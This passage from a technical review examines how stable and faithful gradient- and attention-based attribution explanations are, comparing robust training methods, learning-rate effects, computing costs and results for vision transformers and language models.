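| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Random words can't have become more faithful, so much of the rise in sufficiency must come from a change in the classifier, which can now classify a review from almost any handful of its words. Integrated Gradients hardly improved compared with random words. Its advantage over them grew from 0.01 to 0.06 in sufficiency and stayed at 0.03 in comprehensiveness. DeepLift did improve, and its advantage grew from 0.05 to 0.30 in sufficiency and from 0.03 to 0.40 in comprehensiveness.

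Li and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starting points. For one pair, the similarity between the sets of top-scored words rose from 0.36 to 0.56. They didn't measure how fast the explanations change with the input, so although the study shows that robust training can make some attributions more faithful, it only indirectly suggests that stable attributions are faithful.

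Lee, Liu and colleagues argue more generally in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that robust interpretations should help reveal faithful ones. In their example, a particular neuron causes a translation model to translate "the doctor" as the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in the training data is male, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only inputs that separate the two can show which interpretation is right, and therefore whether the model is biased.

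This argument supports discarding interpretations that fail on new inputs. Testing on new inputs is much broader than testing small changes to the same input, but passing this test doesn't show that an interpretation is faithful, as the constant heatmap demonstrates. Lee and colleagues themselves call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient.

### Changing the explanation or changing the model

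Whether a gradient of 0.14 for the sine function is correct depends on how the developer obtained it. If it came from SmoothGrad and the original function still makes the predictions, it is wrong because it doesn't match their sensitivity to small changes in the input. It is correct if the developer retrained the model until its output became 0.14·sin(100x)/100. In the error bound, post-hoc smoothing lowers L without changing K, while training lowers K.

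An auditor can't distinguish these cases from the explanation alone, however stable it is. The auditor would have to change the input slightly, run the model that makes the decisions, and compare the change in its output with the change the explanation predicts.

Shanklin and colleagues cite official US guidance that a lender's reasons for refusing a loan must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". Suppose a model refuses one applicant mainly because of debts and a nearly identical applicant mainly because of income. Smoothing the explanations could give both applicants the same reason, which looks fairer, but the reason would be wrong for one of them. If the lender wants to give similar applicants similar reasons, it should use a model that treats them similarly.

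Explanations of a retrained model can't account for decisions the earlier model made. Someone investigating last year's refusals needs explanations of last year's model, even if they are unstable.

### Why debugging may need the unstable details

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, with different noisy pixels affecting different images. A developer debugging the classifier may want to see these erratic influences. They add that an explanation meant to show only what distinguishes the classes in the world would leave those pixels out, and so may have to be more stable than the model.

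A developer who uses only one kind of explanation can miss a fault in the model. Suppose the output depends on one pixel and rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel's value goes from 0.495 to 0.505. In the middle of this rise, the plain gradient is 100, which shows that an invisible change can flip the result. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.25 gives only 1.6, and a developer could overlook the pixel among many others with similar scores. But if the pixel's value is 0, the plain gradient is also 0, and the pixel seems irrelevant. SmoothGrad gives 0.22 there, because some of the noisy copies land on the rise. A developer looking for this fault should therefore compute both and, if they differ greatly, test the model directly at intermediate pixel values.

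## What stability costs in accuracy and computing time

Retraining a network for stable attributions avoids the faithfulness problem of post-hoc smoothing, but it takes computing time and may lower accuracy. The reported drops in accuracy vary widely. For example, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point for self-explaining networks on MNIST, but by 20% for interval training on images of blood cells. These figures are hard to compare because the studies used different data, networks and measures of stability.

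### One protocol for seven kinds of training

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared ordinary training with six alternatives on the same data. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) from scratch on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes.

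Their attribution is the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability. To measure its sensitivity, they search for the small perturbation that changes its direction most:

R = max ‖φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ − φ(x′)/‖φ(x′)‖‖ = 2·sin(α/2),

where α is the angle between the two attributions. R is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. A small extra term discourages perturbations that change the log-probabilities. Like a cosine penalty, R ignores the length of the gradients.

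| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity | Cost of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | Same as ordinary |
| Smooth activation added afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | Same as ordinary |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About 4 times the time |
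| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | 2 forward and 2 backward passes |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | 2 forward and 2 backward passes |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | Same as ordinary |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network towards weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The learning rate scales how far each training step moves the weights.

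For ResNet-50, the larger learning rate reduced the angle between the attributions from about 35° to 6°, and accuracy rose by six points. The gradient penalty did about as well but took four times as long. The transformer's gradients were already fairly stable, so they had less room to improve.

Replacing ReLU with softplus after training produced the lowest sensitivity, but it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Accuracy probably fell because the gap between softplus and ReLU, which is large at β = 1, builds up over dozens of layers. A developer could keep the original network for predictions and use the softplus copy only for explanations, but the explanations would describe a classifier that performs no better than chance.

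The search for the worst perturbation seems to have been weak. It took only 10 steps, and for several networks random perturbations changed the attribution more. With the larger learning rate, R was 0.10 under attack and 0.15 under random noise, and with softplus added afterwards it was 0.00 and 0.13. The worst perturbation can't have less effect than a random one of the same size, so unless the random ones were larger, the search missed the worst cases. One possible reason is that, in a ReLU network, the search uses only the curvature from the softmax and can't detect kinks. Under random noise, the larger learning rate reduced ResNet-50's sensitivity only from 0.23 to 0.15.

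### From learning rate to input curvature

The proposed mechanism starts with the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. If this curvature is h near a minimum, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. When h exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 2/η. Mehrpanah and colleagues raised ResNet-50's learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5, which lowers this limit from 400 to 4.

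The next step links sensitivity to the weights with sensitivity to the input. For a single unit g(w·x), the gradient with respect to the weights is g′·x and the gradient with respect to the input is g′·w, so the input gradient is ‖w‖/‖x‖ times as long as the weight gradient. If the output responds little to changes in the weights, it also responds little to changes in the input, as long as the weights are not large compared with the input. An inequality from earlier work extends this to multilayer networks, with a factor c that combines such ratios across the layers.

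The argument assumes that

- training is close to convergence,
- the loss is twice differentiable in both the weights and the input, and
- c does not fall as the learning rate rises.

They checked the last assumption only on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. The argument also doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which are the usual choice for transformers.

Even with these assumptions, a lower limit doesn't guarantee lower curvature. A network trained at the small rate could have a curvature of 2, far below its limit of 400, and one trained at the large rate could have a curvature of 3. Mehrpanah and colleagues rely on evidence that curvature stays close to the limit in practice.

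The result also concerns the size of the input curvature, whereas R measures direction. In a linear model with two classes, the gradient of the log-probability always lies along w₁ − w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the gradients of the logits, so R is zero however large the softmax curvature is. The theory alone therefore can't explain why R fell so much.

In the experiments, the attributions became more stable as the learning rate rose, until very large rates made them less stable again. On MNIST, the effect appeared long before training converged. The transformer diverged when all its layers used a high rate, so its final layer used a rate ten times lower than the rest.

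### Why attention scores behave differently

A transformer divides an image into patches. In each attention layer, a softmax gives every patch a set of weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information it takes from each of the others. Some attribution methods use these weights as scores, so the stability of the scores doesn't depend directly on the gradient.

The more concentrated the attention weights can become, the further they can move. With two patches, weights that can range from (1, 0) to (0, 1) can move by up to 1.41. If they must stay between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), they can move by only 0.28. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure concentration with entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equal. A larger learning rate tends to enlarge the matrices used to compute attention, which allows lower entropy and so larger changes. Their proof limits only the largest possible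 change, and an actual attack may cause a smaller one.

One experiment tested the role of the softmax by replacing softmax attention with a version whose weights don't have to add up to 1. The table shows the sensitivity of five attention-based attributions on Imagenette.

| Attribution | Softmax, ordinary | Softmax, larger rate | No softmax, ordinary | No softmax, larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
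| Last layer's attention | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

Attention rollout and attention flow both trace attention through successive layers. With softmax, the larger learning rate made both much less stable. Without softmax, the larger rate made three of the five attributions more stable, but only attention flow ended up more stable than in the ordinary softmax network. The improvement also depended on using the GELU activation function, and a changed attention layer can't reuse pretrained weights.

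The ordinary softmax network's attention was stable largely because it was almost uniform, with an average entropy of 5.26 out of a maximum of 5.27. Attention that gives every patch nearly the same weight can't change much, but it is also little help in identifying which patches matter. With the larger learning rate, the maps became more specific and less stable, and their entropy fell to 5.03, about the same as an even split over 150 of the 196 patches.

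### Must accuracy fall?

Stabilizing gradients must reduce accuracy only if the classes require a sharply curved boundary. The gradient of the score that separates two classes is perpendicular to the boundary between them. If the correct boundary is a circle of radius 0.5, moving 0.1 along it turns the gradient by about 11°. No training method can reduce this angle without moving the boundary and misclassifying some inputs. Where the correct boundary is nearly straight, training can remove unnecessary curvature without reducing accuracy.

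Removing unnecessary curvature can even raise accuracy by reducing overfitting, as Dombrowski and colleagues' weakest Hessian penalty may have done on CIFAR-10.

The gains on Imagenette may also be large because the baseline was weak. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports 96.3% on the same dataset with a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained from scratch. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once the loss reached a set value, to compare networks that fit the training data equally well. They also kept the baseline's learning rate low because several of the alternatives diverged at higher rates. These choices are reasonable for isolating the effect of curvature, but the results don't show that a well-tuned network at 96% would also become more accurate.

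Each alternative method's own setting was tuned at the low learning rate, so the experiments don't show how well a gradient penalty would work at a moderately higher rate. A higher learning rate doesn't increase the computing time per step, but finding the highest rate that works takes several training runs, some of which diverge.

The ranking of the methods changed with the data. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty raised sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.57, while the larger learning rate lowered it to 0.24 and adversarial training lowered it to 0.18. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, the larger learning rate hardly helped a small vision transformer, lowering its sensitivity only from 0.69 to 0.65. Mehrpanah and colleagues list full ImageNet and pretrained transformers as open problems.

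### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues report much larger losses. They combined adversarial training with a block that smooths the network's feature maps. This block follows the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each channel spatially with a Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with a learned layer, and adds the result to the original feature map.

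| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, adversarial and smoothed | Output instability, ordinary | Output instability, adversarial | Output instability, adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

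Output instability here is Agarwal and colleagues' relative output stability for plain gradients, where lower is better. By this measure, adversarial training made explanations less stable on all three datasets, and smoothing restored only part of the lost stability. However, smaller logits make explanations look less stable on this measure, and adversarial training often produces less confident networks, which could explain the apparent drop in stability.

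Adding Gaussian noise to the image changed the heatmaps less after adversarial training, and smoothing reduced the change further. Smoothing had little effect on faithfulness in most of the tests.

The 25-point loss on ImageNette is surprisingly large, because the adversarial training there let each pixel change by only one grey level. All three networks used the same training settings, which may have suited ordinary training best. Mehrpanah and colleagues lost no accuracy with adversarial training on the same images, but their perturbations were much weaker.

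In a user study, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience viewed gradient heatmaps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They rated from 1 to 5 how sufficient the explanation was and how much it made them trust the classification.

| Rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

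In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of participants found the smoothed network's heatmap the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarial network's and 15% chose the ordinary network's. But the study didn't test whether the heatmaps helped people predict what the networks would do. Participants placed the most trust in a network that makes about twice as many errors as the ordinary one on both datasets, so cleaner heatmaps may lead people to trust a worse classifier.

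### Training costs and explanation costs

The table compares the main approaches. The figures come from studies with different networks and hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

| Approach | Cost of a training step (ordinary = 1) | Cost of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger learning rate, softplus or weight decay | 1 | 1 gradient |
| R2ET | 1, plus 2 backward passes | 1 gradient |
| Gradient penalty | 2.7 to 4 | 1 gradient |
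| 1-Lipschitz layers | 3 to 6 | 1 gradient |
| Interval training | 1, plus about 4 forward passes | 1 gradient |
| Adversarial training with 1 to 40 search steps | 2 to 41 | 1 gradient |
| Search for the largest change in attribution, 40 steps | More than 41 | 1 gradient |
| SmoothGrad | No retraining | 50 gradients |
| Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients | No retraining | 200 gradients, plus about 25% |
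| Pixel certificates | No retraining | 100 attributions |

Retraining takes less computing time than averaging only if people request enough explanations. Suppose training passes over 10,000 images 100 times, which is a million single-image steps. A gradient penalty that quadruples training time adds the equivalent of three million of these steps. SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies adds 49 gradients to each explanation. If a gradient takes about as long as a training step on one image, the penalty takes less time overall after about 61,000 explanations. A guarantee based on averaging would need many more than 50 copies, so retraining would save time after fewer explanations.

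### Pretrained vision transformers

Retraining a large pretrained model from scratch is often too expensive, so post-hoc methods are the obvious choice. Myana and colleagues tested their entropy-regularised method on pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers. They report that, on average across all models and measures, it was about 47 times as stable as the next-best method and about as faithful.

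Most of this advantage probably comes from scale. The method spreads each change in the output over about 150,000 pixel values in nearly equal shares, so the scores and their changes are tiny. For ViT-Base, the method's max-sensitivity was about 1,600 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients. Dividing the change in the attribution by the attribution's length reduced the advantage to a factor of about 4.

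Fine-tuning takes less computation than full retraining. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to rely on the same parts of an object after the image was flipped or rotated. Their method adds image regions one at a time to find a small set that is enough for the model to recognise the class. They then train the model to rank the corresponding regions highest in the transformed image. On 100 ImageNet classes, ViT-B/16's stability score rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while its accuracy fell by 0.28 points. On the full ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.30 points for two convolutional networks.

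These losses are small, but this is a different kind of stability. Flipping an image moves it far in pixel space, so the score doesn't measure how fast the attribution changes near the original image. The search also takes a lot of computation. For example, choosing 5 regions out of 50 one at a time means scoring 240 candidate sets.

### Language models

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy a language model loses under a Lipschitz constraint. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so they rescaled it. They also removed the normalisation layers, turned each skip connection into a weighted average, and limited the spectral norms of the weight matrices after every training step.

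| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy at predicting the next token |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None | 39.4% |

All four models had about 145 million parameters. The one that matched the unconstrained baseline needed four times as much training text, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful as a certificate. Its true Lipschitz constant is probably far smaller, since its largest internal activation on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. A model with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, had a bound below 2 and reached a lower loss than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

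Even a bound of 10 guarantees little about how the model responds to edited text. The model represents each token as a vector with a root-mean-square size of at most 1, so replacing a token can move its vector by up to 2. The logits can then move by up to 20, which is enough to change the prediction. The study didn't measure explanations, and stable gradient attributions would also require a bound on the curvature.

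Tests of explanation stability in language models have mostly compared existing methods or models:

- *Paraphrased inputs.* *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) found that paraphrasing reduced a consistency score for BERT's SHAP explanations by 11% to 14%. The score was already low, at 0.11 on test sentences from a set of film reviews.
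- *Changed prompts.* *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of prompts. The rankings from its proposed attribution method stayed fairly stable, with some variation under paraphrasing.
- *Retrained models.* *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, from five random starting points. The order of importance of neighbouring words was unstable for 14.5% of pairs. Here the model changed and the input stayed the same, so a Lipschitz constraint on the explanation map would not address the problem.

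*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains small language models to match chosen attributions. It reports better accuracy and more robust predictions, but neither result measures how fast the attributions change with the input. Paraphrases are an imperfect test of this because they can slightly alter the meaning, and a faithful explanation may then need to change. A direct test would be to train language models with and without a curvature penalty, then search for small changes to the word vectors that alter the attribution but not the prediction.
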